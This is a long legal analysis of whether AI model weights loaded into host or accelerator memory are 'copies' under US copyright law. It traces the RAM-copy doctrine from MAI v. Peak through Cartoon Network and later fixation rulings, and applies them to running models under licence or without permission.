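# Whether AI model weights loaded into computer memory count as copies under copyright law

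## How model weights reach memory, and what copyright law asks about them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training and that, together with the model's architecture, determine its output. To run the model, a computer has to load them from storage into working memory, usually the memory attached to a graphics processor. Copyright owners control the copying of their works, so it matters whether loading the weights makes a copy. Lawyers have argued about the same question for ordinary software since the early 1990s, and US, EU and UK law handle it differently. No court appears to have decided it for model weights. The answer affects what a developer can do about a customer who breaches a model licence, and how the law treats someone who steals weights and runs them.

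### From file to accelerator memory

Before training, a language model is little more than an architecture, which specifies the model's layers and the arithmetic in each one. Its numbers, called weights, carry no information yet. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), law professor Lemley and computer scientist Cooper describe the result as a fixed set of weights that encode information derived from the training data. Further training can change the weights, but using the model does not. Lemley and Cooper add that even the people who build models typically do not know which weights hold a given piece of information.

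Qwen-1.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates how weights usually reach memory. It is one of 22 models that *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) used to measure how vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, starts up. The model has about 1.8 billion weights, which take up about 3.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, or two bytes each. Weights make up almost all the data that has to be moved into memory. The architecture is usually stored in a separate file, and vLLM builds the empty structure from it in only about a tenth of a second, whatever the model's size.

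Many developers now release models in a format called safetensors. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header followed by the raw numbers. The header records where each tensor (a block of weights belonging together) begins and ends in the file. The file does nothing while it is stored on disk, and Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call a model by itself "an inert artifact".

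A program loads the model in two steps. It first reads the tensors from disk into host memory, the computer's main memory, and then copies them to accelerator memory, the graphics processor's own. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence as the heaviest data transfer in start-up. For Qwen-1.8B, a small model, Kabakibo and colleagues measured a loading time of roughly half a second to a second, with the file's contents already in host memory, where the operating system keeps recently read files for reuse. A machine that has just loaded this model may therefore hold the same 3.6 gigabytes on disk, in host memory and in accelerator memory.

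Kabakibo and colleagues also tested a loader that moves weights into accelerator memory without first staging them in host memory. Some graphics processors share memory with the host, and *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) points out that such a processor can read the file's contents where they already are, although the standard software still makes a second copy. The number of memory copies therefore depends on the equipment and the loader, but in all of these arrangements the weights end up in working memory.

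Operators also load weights repeatedly. According to Yuan and colleagues, this happens when a provider activates a rarely used model on request, adds machines during a burst of demand, updates the weights, or restarts after a crash. In their measurements, a complete start-up, including loading, took around 50 seconds for models with under 10 billion weights and around 300 seconds for those with over 400 billion.

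Once loaded, the weights normally stay in memory for as long as the operator keeps the model running to answer requests. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that the processor reads the weights on every pass through the model but never modifies them, and that one deployment may answer millions of requests from the same loaded set. They describe accelerator memory as a "stable, read-only store of model parameters" rather than transient working memory. This is an engineering judgement from a paper about protecting weights from theft, and it does not settle what "stable" means in a statute.

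Some data in accelerator memory changes from request to request. *Oneiros* (2025) identifies two main occupants, the weights and the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text in progress and grows as that text gets longer. The KV cache is tied to particular requests, while the weights are used for all of them and stay in memory until the operator unloads the model, another model replaces it, or the memory loses power and empties. How long they stay varies a good deal with the serving set-up.

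### Copies and fixation in US law

Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives a copyright owner the exclusive rights to reproduce the work in copies, prepare derivative works, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display the work publicly, with a separate performance right for sound recordings. The list does not include running or using a work. A developer who objects to someone running a model therefore has to show that the person did one of the listed acts, and reproduction is the obvious candidate.

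The reproduction right covers reproducing a work "in copies", and two definitions in section 101 of title 17 of the U.S. Code determine what that phrase means. The Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a fixed version of the work. The method of fixing does not matter, but people must be able to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from the object, using a machine if necessary. A work is fixed when its embodiment in such an object, "by or under the authority of the author, is sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to do so "for a period of more than transitory duration".

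Under US law, then, a copy is a physical object. Loading a model may turn a chip already in the machine into a copy by fixing a work in it. Whether it does depends on two elements that are easy to confuse.

One requirement is embodiment, which means the work has to be in the object in a form that somebody can get back out. Lemley and Cooper note that the form can be completely different from the original, since a computer that stores a book as electrical impulses still contains a copy of the book, but that the object must actually store the work rather than merely have the potential to generate it. It is hard to dispute that the weights as a whole are embodied in accelerator memory, because the processor continually reads them back. Jain and colleagues review attacks in which an outsider extracts the contents of accelerator memory, and argue that the raw bytes are enough to reconstruct the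 model.

The other element, duration, is open to real dispute because the Act doesn't specify a number of seconds. The House committee report on the 1976 Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code under section 106, gives an example at the short end: showing images on a screen does not reproduce them, though it may infringe the separate right of display. Weights that stay unchanged in a processor for a week are far less fleeting than an image on a screen, but unlike a file on a disk, they are lost when the power goes off.

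*Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, shows why weights on disk are easier to classify as copies than weights in memory. It divides the definition of a copy into fixation and perceptibility, and treats the weights as fixed because they are static files on physical media that do not change from one use to the next, unlike the signal of a live broadcast. Weights loaded into memory also stay the same between uses, but they need power to persist.

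Lemley and Cooper argue that the statutory definitions, taken literally, make infringement by copying impossible. Infringing the reproduction right requires a copy, a copy requires that the work be fixed, and a work is fixed only when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". The only copy that could infringe is therefore one that the author authorised, which presumably does not infringe. Applied to weights, the literal reading would mean that loading a model makes a copy when a licensee does it but not when a thief does.

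No court is likely to accept this reading, and Lemley and Cooper do not suggest that one should. They write that courts have consistently ignored the problem, or perhaps never noticed it. Two earlier scholars, Tony Reese and Tyler Ochoa, had touched on the wording in footnotes. The problem seems to arise because Congress used one definition both for protection and for infringement. Under section 102(a), a work has to be fixed before copyright protects it. Requiring the author's authority makes sense for that purpose, though not as a test for infringement. If a listener secretly records an improvised lecture, the recording should not count as the lecturer's own act of fixing the work for protection.

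Lemley and Cooper conclude that plain meaning is an unreliable guide to this part of the Act and that courts may have to turn to policy, logic and the purpose of the law. That seems right for the phrase about the author's authority, but less clearly so for the duration requirement. When the House committee explained what it means to reproduce a work, it repeated the requirement of "more than transitory duration" and left out the phrase about authority. The committee evidently meant the time requirement to apply to infringing copies, so a court that disregards the authority phrase still has to decide how long a copy must last to count.

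EU and UK law, unlike US law, set no minimum duration for a reproduction, because both expressly include temporary or transient ones. The dispute there is instead about the exceptions that permit certain short-lived copies.

### Two works in one set of numbers

All these definitions refer to a *work*, so it matters whose work a file of weights might contain. There are two candidates, with different owners.

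The first is the set of weights itself, as the developer's own work. A developer who sues a customer for running a model outside its licence has to rely on this work, but it is uncertain whether the weights qualify for protection. Section 102 protects "original works of authorship" and excludes any process, system or method of operation, while the individual weights are set by a training algorithm rather than a person. The Act does protect computer programs, which section 101 defines as sets of statements or instructions for use in a computer to bring about a certain result, but it is unclear whether a few billion numbers fit that definition. If copyright does not protect the weights, loading them duplicates data without copying a work of the developer's.

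The second candidate is other people's works. Training can imprint a text so strongly that the model can reproduce it nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Lemley and Cooper regard successful extraction of such a text as evidence that the weights encode it, but *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2026) denies that extraction necessarily shows a copy inside the model. US courts have not yet addressed the issue, and a German and an English court reached opposite results in 2025. Novelists, songwriters and publishers could sue, and the possible defendants include the developer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a model is itself a copy of such works and fair use does not excuse it, a court might forbid its distribution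 or even order copies of the model destroyed.

The two questions are independent. Weights could contain a protected novel whether or not they are protected as the developer's work. Embodiment also works differently in the two cases. The developer's work, if there is one, is the string of numbers itself, and anyone can check that the numbers in memory match those on disk. A memorised novel is spread through the weights, where nobody can yet locate it, and the model may reproduce it in response to some prompts but not others. Only the analysis of duration is identical for both claims, because the same chip holds the same bits for the same length of time.

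### Why the memory copy can decide a case

Suppose a company downloads a model under a licence that permits research but forbids commercial use. The download puts a copy on the company's disk with the developer's permission. A year later, the company loads the same file and starts selling the model's answers. It makes no new copy on disk, does not alter the model, and sends customers only text, so it distributes no copy of the weights. If it reproduced the weights at all when it began to sell, it did so only in host memory and accelerator memory.

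If those memory contents are a copy, the developer can sue the company for copyright infringement, arguing that it reproduced a protected work without permission. The developer still has to show that copyright protects the weights, and that the ban on commercial use limits the permission itself rather than being only a promise. If the memory contents are not a copy, the developer probably has only a claim for breach of contract.

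Much commercial practice is less simple than this example. A company that expands its service will often download the weights from remote storage to the disks of new servers. Each disk then holds a durable copy, whether or not the weights in memory also count as a copy. The memory question therefore matters most to an operator who keeps one file on one machine and only loads it.

It also matters less to a novelist whose book the model has memorised. The developer could license its own rights in the weights, but not her rights in the book. If the weights do contain a copy of the book, then under Lemley and Cooper's analysis the original download was a reproduction of it, even if no one ever prompts the model for the text. She can then sue over the file on the disk, subject to fair use, without proving anything about what happened when the company loaded the model into memory.

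## The view that loading weights into memory makes a copy

A developer who sues a company merely for loading a model outside its licence would probably start with *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in April 1993. The case led to the RAM-copy doctrine, the rule that loading a program into a computer's working memory (random-access memory, or RAM) makes a copy of it. *Fixing RAM Copies* (Perzanowski, 2010) describes *MAI* as the first case to address the question directly, and reports that most courts have followed it while scholars have kept criticising it.

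### The repair visit in MAI v. Peak

MAI made and serviced computers and wrote their operating system. Peak competed with MAI for the servicing work. When a customer's computer developed a fault, a Peak technician switched it on, which loaded MAI's operating system from disk into memory. The technician read the system's error log to diagnose the fault, and switched the computer off after the repair. According to the case-law site Internet Library, Peak neither made nor took away a permanent copy.

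MAI licensed its software rather than selling it. A typical licence, which Perzanowski quotes, let customers give access only to their own employees, MAI's representatives and people MAI had authorised in writing. Peak's technicians were in none of these groups. Peak conceded, as the law firm Vondran Legal notes, that its technicians ran the operating system and that switching on a machine loaded it into RAM. It argued that the contents of RAM are not fixed, so loading makes no copy.

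Digital Law Online's *RAM Copies* reprints the passage in which the Ninth Circuit rejected this defence. The court reasoned that if Peak could load the software, view the error log and diagnose the fault, then the version in memory was stable enough for someone to perceive it for more than a transitory duration. It added that Peak had pointed to no specific facts suggesting otherwise.

The Ninth Circuit knew of no case that specifically held that loading software into RAM makes a copy. In *Apple Computer v. Formula International*, a district court had remarked that loading a program into RAM would be only "a temporary fixation". The Ninth Circuit took this as support, but admitted that it did not settle the matter. It also found general authority that loading software into a computer makes a copy, but called that authority "somewhat troubling" because it did not distinguish RAM from a hard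 disk or a read-only chip. The court still held that loading software into RAM makes a copy, because people can perceive, reproduce or communicate the program from RAM.

The judges did not say how long the operating system stayed in memory during a repair, although the statute requires more than a transitory duration. Perzanowski complains that they recited facts without connecting them to that requirement. The judges also did not address the House committee report on the 1976 Act, which lists works captured momentarily in a computer's memory among the things that are not fixed. Another critic, in FindLaw's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Difference Between Software Copyright Use and Proliferation*, objected that the court spent less than a page on the question and relied on cases about permanent copies.

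The error log was also an odd choice of evidence, because the technician saw the software's output and not the software itself. The fact that the machine worked would have been better evidence, since it could only work by reading the program's instructions back out of memory.

Perzanowski distinguishes two readings of the case. On the "hard" reading, which most courts have preferred, everything in RAM is a copy, however briefly it stays there. On the "soft" reading, the contents of RAM can be a copy if the facts of the case satisfy the statute. Perzanowski finds the soft reading more defensible but hard to reconcile with the opinion's sweeping language. A developer suing over model weights doesn't need the hard reading, because it has a good argument under the soft one that weights a company keeps loaded for a whole day are a copy.

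### Minutes and fractions of a second

About three weeks after its victory, MAI wrote to independent repair companies telling them to stop loading its software. Seven of them sued MAI under antitrust law in a federal court in Virginia, and MAI counterclaimed for copyright infringement. In *Advanced Computer Services of Michigan, Inc. v. MAI Systems Corporation*, Judge Ellis (1994) agreed with the Ninth Circuit and supplied much of the reasoning that court had left out.

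The repair companies first argued that a copy has to be a material object, and that a program in RAM is only a collection of electrical charges. Ellis answered that Congress had extended protection to computer programs in 1980, and that the Act covers works people can perceive only with a machine. He concluded that the electrical impulses are material objects. He could have reached the same result more simply by treating the memory chip as the object and the charges as the way it holds the program.

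The repair companies also argued that a program in RAM is too short-lived to count as a copy, because it disappears when the computer is turned off. Ellis thought this helped MAI. If the owner left the computer on for months or years, or for its whole working life, the program in its memory would be "essentially permanent" and plainly a copy. But if someone switched the machine off within seconds or fractions of a second of loading the program, the version in RAM would arguably be too ephemeral. Ellis did not have to decide where between these cases the line falls, because the repair companies kept MAI's programs in memory for minutes or longer, and he held that this was enough.

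The ruling makes duration a question of fact, which the Ninth Circuit had not clearly done. It also means that a program can be fixed in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, if the program actually stays there long enough.

The repair companies also argued that people in the computer industry do not call loading "copying", and pointed out that MAI's own licence forbade customers to copy the software, even though they had to load it to use it. Ellis rejected this argument because the Act defines the term, and neither industry usage nor a licence can change that definition. A similar argument could easily arise in a case about AI, but on Ellis's reasoning, an engineer's description of loaded weights as "runtime state", or as a "stable" store, would not decide whether they are a copy.

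The Ninth Circuit applied its earlier ruling in *Triad Systems v. Southeastern Express* (1995), another dispute between a computer maker and an independent repair company. It rejected the repair company's fair use defence but added little about how long a copy must last.

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit followed *MAI* in *Stenograph v. Bossard* (1998). A court-reporting firm had installed and used a transcription program without permission, and the court held that loading the program onto a computer and using it amounted to copying. The installation weakens the case as support for the claim that loading a program into memory is enough to make a copy, because installing a program usually leaves a copy on the disk as well.

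*Quantum Systems Integrators v. Sprint Nextel* (2009) is more relevant. Sprint's computers automatically loaded Quantum's software into RAM when they started up. Sprint relied on *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 case in which the Second Circuit held that data passing through a buffer for about a second was not fixed. The Fourth Circuit found that case clearly different because Quantum's software stayed in memory for as long as the computers were running. The Fourth Circuit's opinion is unpublished and so does not bind later panels, but it shows that a court can accept that some data in memory is too fleeting to be fixed and still hold that a running program is a copy.

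### What Congress and the Copyright Office assumed

The idea that loading makes a copy is older than *MAI*. Congress left the treatment of computers largely open in the 1976 Act while it waited for advice from the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), which it had created in 1974. In its 1978 report, CONTU took the view that placing a work in a computer makes a copy, reasoning that the work must be fixed because the computer can reproduce it repeatedly once it is stored. CONTU therefore recommended that people who rightfully possess a program be allowed to load it, and Congress enacted a narrower version in 1980 as section 117(a).

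CONTU's opinion carries some weight because Congress legislated in response to it. But CONTU wrote about computer storage in general and did not distinguish disks from volatile memory. The same weakness troubled the Ninth Circuit in its other authorities.

Congress responded to *MAI* in 1998 by adding section 117(c). This allows the owner or lessee of a machine to make a copy of a program, or have someone else make it, purely by switching the machine on for maintenance or repair. The machine must already lawfully contain an authorised copy of the program. The repairer may not use the new copy for anything else and must destroy it immediately after the work. This rule would have protected Peak's technicians when they loaded the operating system, but it does not cover a company that loads a model to answer customers' questions, because that is not maintenance or repair.

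Section 117(c) can be read as endorsing the general rule because Congress wrote an exception to it, when it could have amended the definition of "fixed" or declared that loading a program is not copying. The exception also uses the word "copy" for what appears in memory when someone switches on a machine. In *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, her testimony to Congress as head of the Copyright Office, Peters (2001) reports that opponents of a broader exemption made much the same argument, saying that such a narrow change had reaffirmed that temporary copies in RAM fall within the reproduction right.

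On the other side, Seltzer's *Content, Sharing, Copyright* correctly notes that Congress overruled the specific result and did not address whether RAM copies should count as copies. This is a good reason not to read section 117(c) as adopting the hard form of the doctrine, since an exception for repairers would make sense even if only some repairs produced copies. The exception is much harder to reconcile with the claim that the contents of RAM are never copies, because Congress would then have exempted something that needed no exemption.

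Litigants had come to take the rule for granted by the time of the first appeal decided under section 117(c), *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware Engineering* (2005). A repair company rebooted its customers' data-storage systems, which loaded the manufacturer's maintenance code into memory. The company did not deny that this copied the code, and the parties instead disputed whether section 117(c)'s exception covered it. Crowell & Moring's *Booting-Caused Program Code Copying Is Not Copyright Infringement* reports that the Federal Circuit lifted the injunction against the company.

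If every load into memory makes a new copy, running one infringing program repeatedly could be a crime under a law Congress passed in 1997. The law made it a crime to wilfully reproduce, within 180 days, copies with a total retail value of more than $1,000. Digital Law Online gives the example of someone who runs an infringing $100 program eleven times, loading it into memory each time, and so arguably makes $1,100 worth of copies. Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, told the Senate that this was not the intention, and that nobody should count a user's incidental copies more than once. He objected only to the repeated counting, and described moving a program from a hard disk into RAM as a kind of copying that Congress had long recognised as necessary. Model weights would raise the same counting problem on a larger scale, since a provider may load one model onto hundreds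 of machines and reload it whenever demand rises.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *DMCA Section 104 Report* (2001), which Congress commissioned in 1998, contains the broadest official statement of the view. Under the Office's test, a work is fixed, and the reproduction right applies, if the work stays in memory long enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it from there. The Office reasoned that a reproduction has economic value because people can do these things with it, and that Congress meant copyright owners to control reproductions that have value.

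The Office did not think every such copy should lead to liability. It rejected a blanket exemption for temporary copies made during lawful use, but it recommended that there be no liability for buffer copies made during a licensed digital performance of music. Its approach was to define copies broadly and make exceptions for harmless ones.

Loaded weights would easily pass this test. They also fit the economic reasoning well, because a model file on a disk can't be used to answer questions or earn money until somebody loads it. But a computer can only use data that it can read, so nearly any data a program uses would last long enough to pass. The test therefore leaves the words "for a period of more than transitory duration" with very little effect, which is roughly why the Second Circuit rejected it in *Cartoon Network*. The Office's report is also only advice, which courts may disregard.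 A developer would do better to rely on Ellis's reasoning, which gives those words a meaning and still treats minutes as enough.

Digital Law Online proposes a test that falls between the two. A work is fixed if somebody could read or copy it at any later time, unless some outside event destroys it first. A program in RAM passes because it stays until something overwrites it or the power goes off, while a film on a screen fails because it fades by itself. Most modern memory is dynamic, so each bit would leak away within a fraction of a second if the hardware did not keep refreshing it. The proposal treats the chips and the refreshing circuit as one system, which holds the data steadily. No court appears to have adopted this test, but it explains better than the error log did why a running program differs from a passing image.

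### Two recent rulings on fixation

The most recent decisions on what "fixed" means concern photographs and news articles on websites. *Urbanimage Media Ltd. v. iHeartMedia, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, involved a radio station's online obituary that included a YouTube video showing a photograph of the musician Tom Waits. The station had embedded the video, meaning that code on its page made each reader's browser fetch it from YouTube. The photograph's owner sued for infringement of the right of public display. iHeartMedia argued that it could not have displayed a copy because it had never stored one.

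The court refused to dismiss the case. It read *MAI* as a ruling about software transferred into a computer's memory, and one that did not exclude other methods of fixing a work. It thought a photograph might be fixed in embedded code stably enough for a visitor to perceive it for more than a transitory duration. The court set no minimum time and did not ask how long any chip had held the image. It seems to have been satisfied that readers could see the picture whenever they opened the page.

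This is a generous approach to duration, and a developer could cite it, but it is weak support. The case was at an early stage and concerned display rather than reproduction, and embedding code contains only the address of a picture. Loaded weights are a much more natural example of fixation because the chip holds the weights themselves.

A year later, the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, addressed embedding in *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*. Judge Higginson (2026) wrote for the court that a website that merely directs a browser to the copyright owner's own copy does not transmit the work, and so does not publicly display it. That ruling casts doubt on the result in *Urbanimage*.

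On fixation, however, the opinion helps the developer. Higginson followed *Cartoon Network* in reading the definition as having two requirements, embodiment and duration, and added that it requires neither permanency nor possession. If fixation does not require permanency, losing the weights when the power goes off does not by itself rule out a copy. Higginson was interpreting the display right, but the reproduction right depends on the same definition of a copy.

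The opinion also cites a 2012 First Circuit decision, which found that religious translations on an archbishop's website had lasted long enough to count as copies because the site displayed them continuously. It contrasts this with a 2020 D.C. Circuit decision, which said that the ephemeral transmission of a picture across the internet does not make a copy. Weights that stay on a processor all day resemble the translations more than the transmission, although the archbishop's server presumably also stored the translations on a disk.

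### Applying the cases to weights

Suppose a company loads a model file it already has onto its graphics processors in the morning and uses it to serve customers until evening.

Duration is the easiest step to establish, because Ellis found minutes sufficient and the company has kept the weights in place for hours. A provider that runs a popular model for weeks comes close to his hypothetical computer that nobody turns off. Holding the weights in accelerator memory rather than the computer's main memory makes no obvious difference, because the statute covers fixation "by any method now known or later developed". MAI's machines also used mostly dynamic memory that needed constant refreshing, so the hardware in those cases was of much the same kind.

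Weights loaded into memory also meet the embodiment requirement, at least if the weights are the developer's own work. The statute lists perceiving, reproducing and communicating as alternatives, and the company can reproduce the weights by writing them back from memory to a disk. The error-log reasoning from *MAI* fits badly here, because nobody looks at weights on a screen and a customer who reads the model's answer doesn't perceive the weights.

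It is less certain that the temporary version many loaders create in host memory counts as a copy. The software may need it for only a second or so before the weights reach the processor, and Ellis did not decide whether a period that short is enough. The developer can usually ignore the host-memory version and rely on the longer-lasting copy in accelerator memory.

The rest of the argument assumes that weights are a computer program and that copyright protects them. In *Advanced Computer Services*, nobody seriously disputed that MAI owned a valid copyright in its software, and the cases that built the doctrine assumed that a protected program existed. A developer cannot make the same assumption about weights, which may not be a program in the statutory sense or a protected work at all. Whether they are a program matters less for fixation, since the definition applies to works of every kind.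 In 1999, for example, a federal court in Utah used *MAI* to find that people who read a church handbook online had copied its text into their computers' memory. Whether weights are protected could end the case, because if no one owns a copyright in them, the developer has no copyright that loading them into memory could infringe.

The rulings also depend on the defendant having no permission. MAI's licence did not allow Peak's technicians to use the software, whereas someone who downloads an open model usually has express permission to load it for at least some purposes.

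## The view that data held only briefly is not a copy

A defendant who loaded a model without permission can still argue that the weights did not stay in memory long enough to become a copy. The leading US authority for this argument is *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). Judge Walker, writing for the Second Circuit, held that television programmes passing through a cable company's buffers were not copied there, because no part of them stayed for more than 1.2 seconds.

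### One second of television

In March 2006 the cable operator Cablevision announced a video recorder that would store customers' recordings on the company's central hard disks instead of in a box beside the television. Cablevision did not ask the studios and networks for a licence, and they sued.

The system split Cablevision's incoming programming into two streams. One went straight to customers as before. The other went to a router, which reformatted the data and held no more than 1.2 seconds of programming at a time. The data then moved to a server buffer, which held no more than a tenth of a second of each channel while the server checked whether any customer wanted to record the programme. If someone did, the server passed the data on towards that customer's space on a hard disk. Either way, the next tenth of a second of programming overwrote the data in the buffer. The router and the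 server buffer both filled up whether or not anyone had asked for a recording, so nobody disputed that Cablevision, not its customers, put the data there.

The trial judge ruled for the studios, reasoning that the data were fixed because the system could clearly reproduce them. Walker thought the judge had addressed embodiment but not duration, which Walker treated as a separate requirement.

Walker accepted that the buffers embodied the programmes, since the router could send the data on and the server could write them to a disk. It did not matter that neither buffer ever held more than a small part of a programme, because every second of the programme passed through in turn. He added that the result might be different if only a single second of a long work were ever held, because that might be too small a portion to count as "a work".

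The studios lost because the data was not held long enough. The system kept each bit of data for no more than 1.2 seconds and automatically overwrote it as soon as it was processed. Walker contrasted this with *MAI v. Peak*, where the program stayed in memory until the user turned the computer off. He described the inquiry as fact-specific and warned that "other factors not present here" could change the analysis significantly, but he did not name any.

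The studios argued that the data lasted long enough for Cablevision to reproduce them, and that this was enough. Walker replied that this reading would make the words about duration redundant. If nobody can reproduce a work from a medium, the work already fails the embodiment requirement, so the phrase "for a period of more than transitory duration" must add something. He rejected the Copyright Office's 2001 test for the same reason. The Office's opinion deserved only as much weight as its reasoning justified, and the Office had not explained why Congress would include words in the definition that had no effect.

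Walker read *MAI* as holding that loading a program into memory *can* make a copy, not that it always does, and he did not say that the Ninth Circuit had decided the case wrongly. The Ninth Circuit had quoted the phrase about duration without analysing it. He inferred that the parties had never argued about it, probably because the program had been in memory for at least several minutes. A case is not a precedent on a point nobody raised. He also had "no quarrel" with Judge Ellis's suggestion that a program might not be fixed if someone switched the computer off within seconds.

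### Other support for a time limit

Another part of the definition of "fixed" supports Walker's reading. Congress provided that a live broadcast counts as fixed if someone records it as it airs. Perzanowski points out that people can perceive and reproduce a live broadcast whether or not the broadcaster is recording it. If being perceptible and reproducible were enough for fixation, the rule would have no purpose.

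In its report on the 1976 Act, the House committee wrote that fixation would exclude "purely evanescent or transient" reproductions. Its examples were pictures on a projection screen or a television, and works "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer". This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the RAM-copy doctrine, under which everything in memory is a copy. But the committee wrote "momentarily", so the passage gives little help to a defendant who kept a program or a set of weights in memory for hours. The committee was also writing at a time when Congress had put off most questions about computers, and Perzanowski accepts that the passage should not settle the matter.

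Some courts have considered the function of data in memory as well as how long they stayed there. In *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), estate agents had posted CoStar's copyrighted photographs of buildings on LoopNet's property website. The Fourth Circuit decided the case mainly on the ground that LoopNet's users, not LoopNet, had done any copying. It also doubted that the versions in LoopNet's memory were fixed. According to Perzanowski, the court described them as an automatic response to a user's request that served only to transmit the user's data. The court treated duration as a question of both time and function, and distinguished *MAI* because the program there had served the computer or its owner.

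Perzanowski finds that distinction strained, because LoopNet plainly used the photographs to run its own site. If courts adopt it, though, it would hurt anyone serving a model, because loaded weights stay on the operator's machine for the operator's own use, much as MAI's operating system did. *CoStar* would be far more useful to a network company whose equipment briefly holds pieces of a weights file while passing them from one customer to another.

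### Where transitory duration ends

*Cartoon Network* left open whether data held for longer than 1.2 seconds but less than several minutes is a copy. The Copyright Office faced this question almost at once. On 16 July 2008, nineteen days before Walker's opinion came out, it had proposed a rule that treated the short buffer copies made during music streaming as "phonorecords", the Act's term for objects in which sounds are fixed. The rule concerned the compulsory licence for musical works, which lets a company make and distribute recordings of a song without negotiating with the song's owner.

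*Compulsory License for Making and Distributing Phonorecords, Including Digital Phonorecord Deliveries* (2008) explains the narrower interim rule that the U.S. Copyright Office issued in November, which took no position on whether buffer copies alone would qualify. The Office did not regard the Second Circuit's decision as definitive and thought its reasoning left "at least something to be desired". The Office read the opinion to mean that 1.2 seconds was too short, that the law did not demand more than several minutes, and that several seconds might be enough. It could find no principle in the opinion for drawing the line. Music publishers and songwriters had complained of a "stopwatch" approach that had no standard behind it. The Office restated its 2001 test but thought the law too uncertain to base a rule on it.

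Perzanowski agrees that Walker offered no usable test, and tries to supply one, partly because the hard doctrine extends copyright into private life. The Act gives owners control over public performance and display, but leaves people free to read a book or play a song at home. If every use of a digital work makes a copy in memory, the reproduction right covers those private uses too. Perzanowski imagines a music licence that lets customers listen to a song only if they give it glowing reviews. A customer who played the song without praising it would normally have broken a contract at most. Under the hard doctrine, the customer would also have infringed copyright and could owe statutory damages of up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

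Perzanowski's test starts from the reasons for protecting only fixed works. A lasting version is evidence of what the author created, and it preserves the work for the public in exchange for the author's exclusive rights. Sand castles, ice sculptures and words written on a frosted window serve these purposes badly, even if they last for hours. He says the same of a draft email that its author leaves open for a day and then discards without saving. He concludes that differences of seconds, minutes or even hours should not decide whether a work is fixed, and that courts should usually consider how long the medium typically holds a work instead of timing each case.

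Perzanowski also argues that it counts against fixation if a machine needs the data in memory to operate, creates them automatically, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. He says courts should also ask whether the version in memory is a substitute for a durable copy, but only in the respects that the reproduction right exists to control, which he takes to be making further copies and, less directly, distributing them. Memory is poorly suited to either because it loses its contents without power. It works very well for accessing and using a work, but he argues that Congress never meant the reproduction right to regulate access or use.

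Under this approach, most data in memory are not copies, and Perzanowski thinks *MAI* was wrongly decided. He makes an exception for data that persist far longer than usual, "perhaps for weeks or months", where a court would have to consider the particular facts carefully. In 2010, he expected such cases to be rare.

Perzanowski's argument from the purposes of fixation seems the weakest. Those purposes explain why an author has to write a work down before claiming protection for it, but a copy can infringe without preserving anything for posterity. A pirated edition harms the author's sales even if somebody burns every volume a month later. Perzanowski also responds to a related objection from William Patry, who wrote a leading copyright treatise and argues that courts should not use these definitions to decide infringement at all. Perzanowski answers that the reproduction right is a right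 to reproduce works "in copies", so courts cannot avoid the definition of that word. That is a good reason to apply the definition, but it does not show that "transitory" has to mean the same length of time for a pirate as for an author seeking protection.

Older case law is also divided. In 1937 the Second Circuit suggested that a reproduction of a painting would be a copy however quickly its colours faded to leave a blank canvas. Perzanowski thinks *Cartoon Network* implicitly abandoned that view. In *Mura v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1965), a New York court held that showing hand puppets on a children's television programme, once for 35 seconds and once for several minutes, did not copy them. The court called the images evanescent and very different in nature from the puppets. Both older cases arose under the 1909 Act, which did not define copies or fixation.

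The argument from function is more persuasive, but a developer can use it too. In *Triad*, the trial court asked what a copy "does, and what it is capable of doing, while it exists", and concluded that a program in memory was the functional equivalent of a longer-lasting copy. The two sides disagree about whether use should count. Almost all the commercial value of a model comes from running it, so a court that counts use will readily treat loaded weights as equivalent to a durable copy. Perzanowski would disregard that value and leave the developer to contract law and the statutes against unauthorised access. His claim that memory is a poor source of further copies depends on the setting, since an operator with ordinary access to the machine can save loaded weights to a disk.

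### How far the Second and Ninth Circuits disagree

Commentators disagreed about whether *Cartoon Network* had created a conflict between the appeals courts. Proskauer's *RAM copying an issue of more than transitory duration* (2008) said it arguably had. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2008) was delighted with the decision but noted that the court had distinguished *MAI*, avoiding a direct conflict. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *"DVR as a Service" Isn't Copyright Infringement*, thought the court had needed to override a lot of adverse precedent and was unsure that other circuits would follow. The studios asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Court invited the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, to comment on the memory question. The Solicitor General replied that the Second Circuit had distinguished *MAI* rather than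 disagreed with it, and in 2009 the Court declined to take the case.

Perzanowski considers this too charitable. The *MAI* opinion gives no duration, so Walker's several minutes were an assumption. Later courts also read *MAI* as covering data held only briefly. In 1999 a federal court in Nevada, which is in the Ninth Circuit, wrote that scanning a picture into a computer could infringe despite "only the briefest of existence" in memory. That is incompatible with *Cartoon Network*. The Ninth Circuit has, however, treated duration as relevant. In a 1998 case about whether changes to a video game produced a derivative work, it described the displays in an earlier case as lacking any permanent form, because "when the game was over, they were gone".

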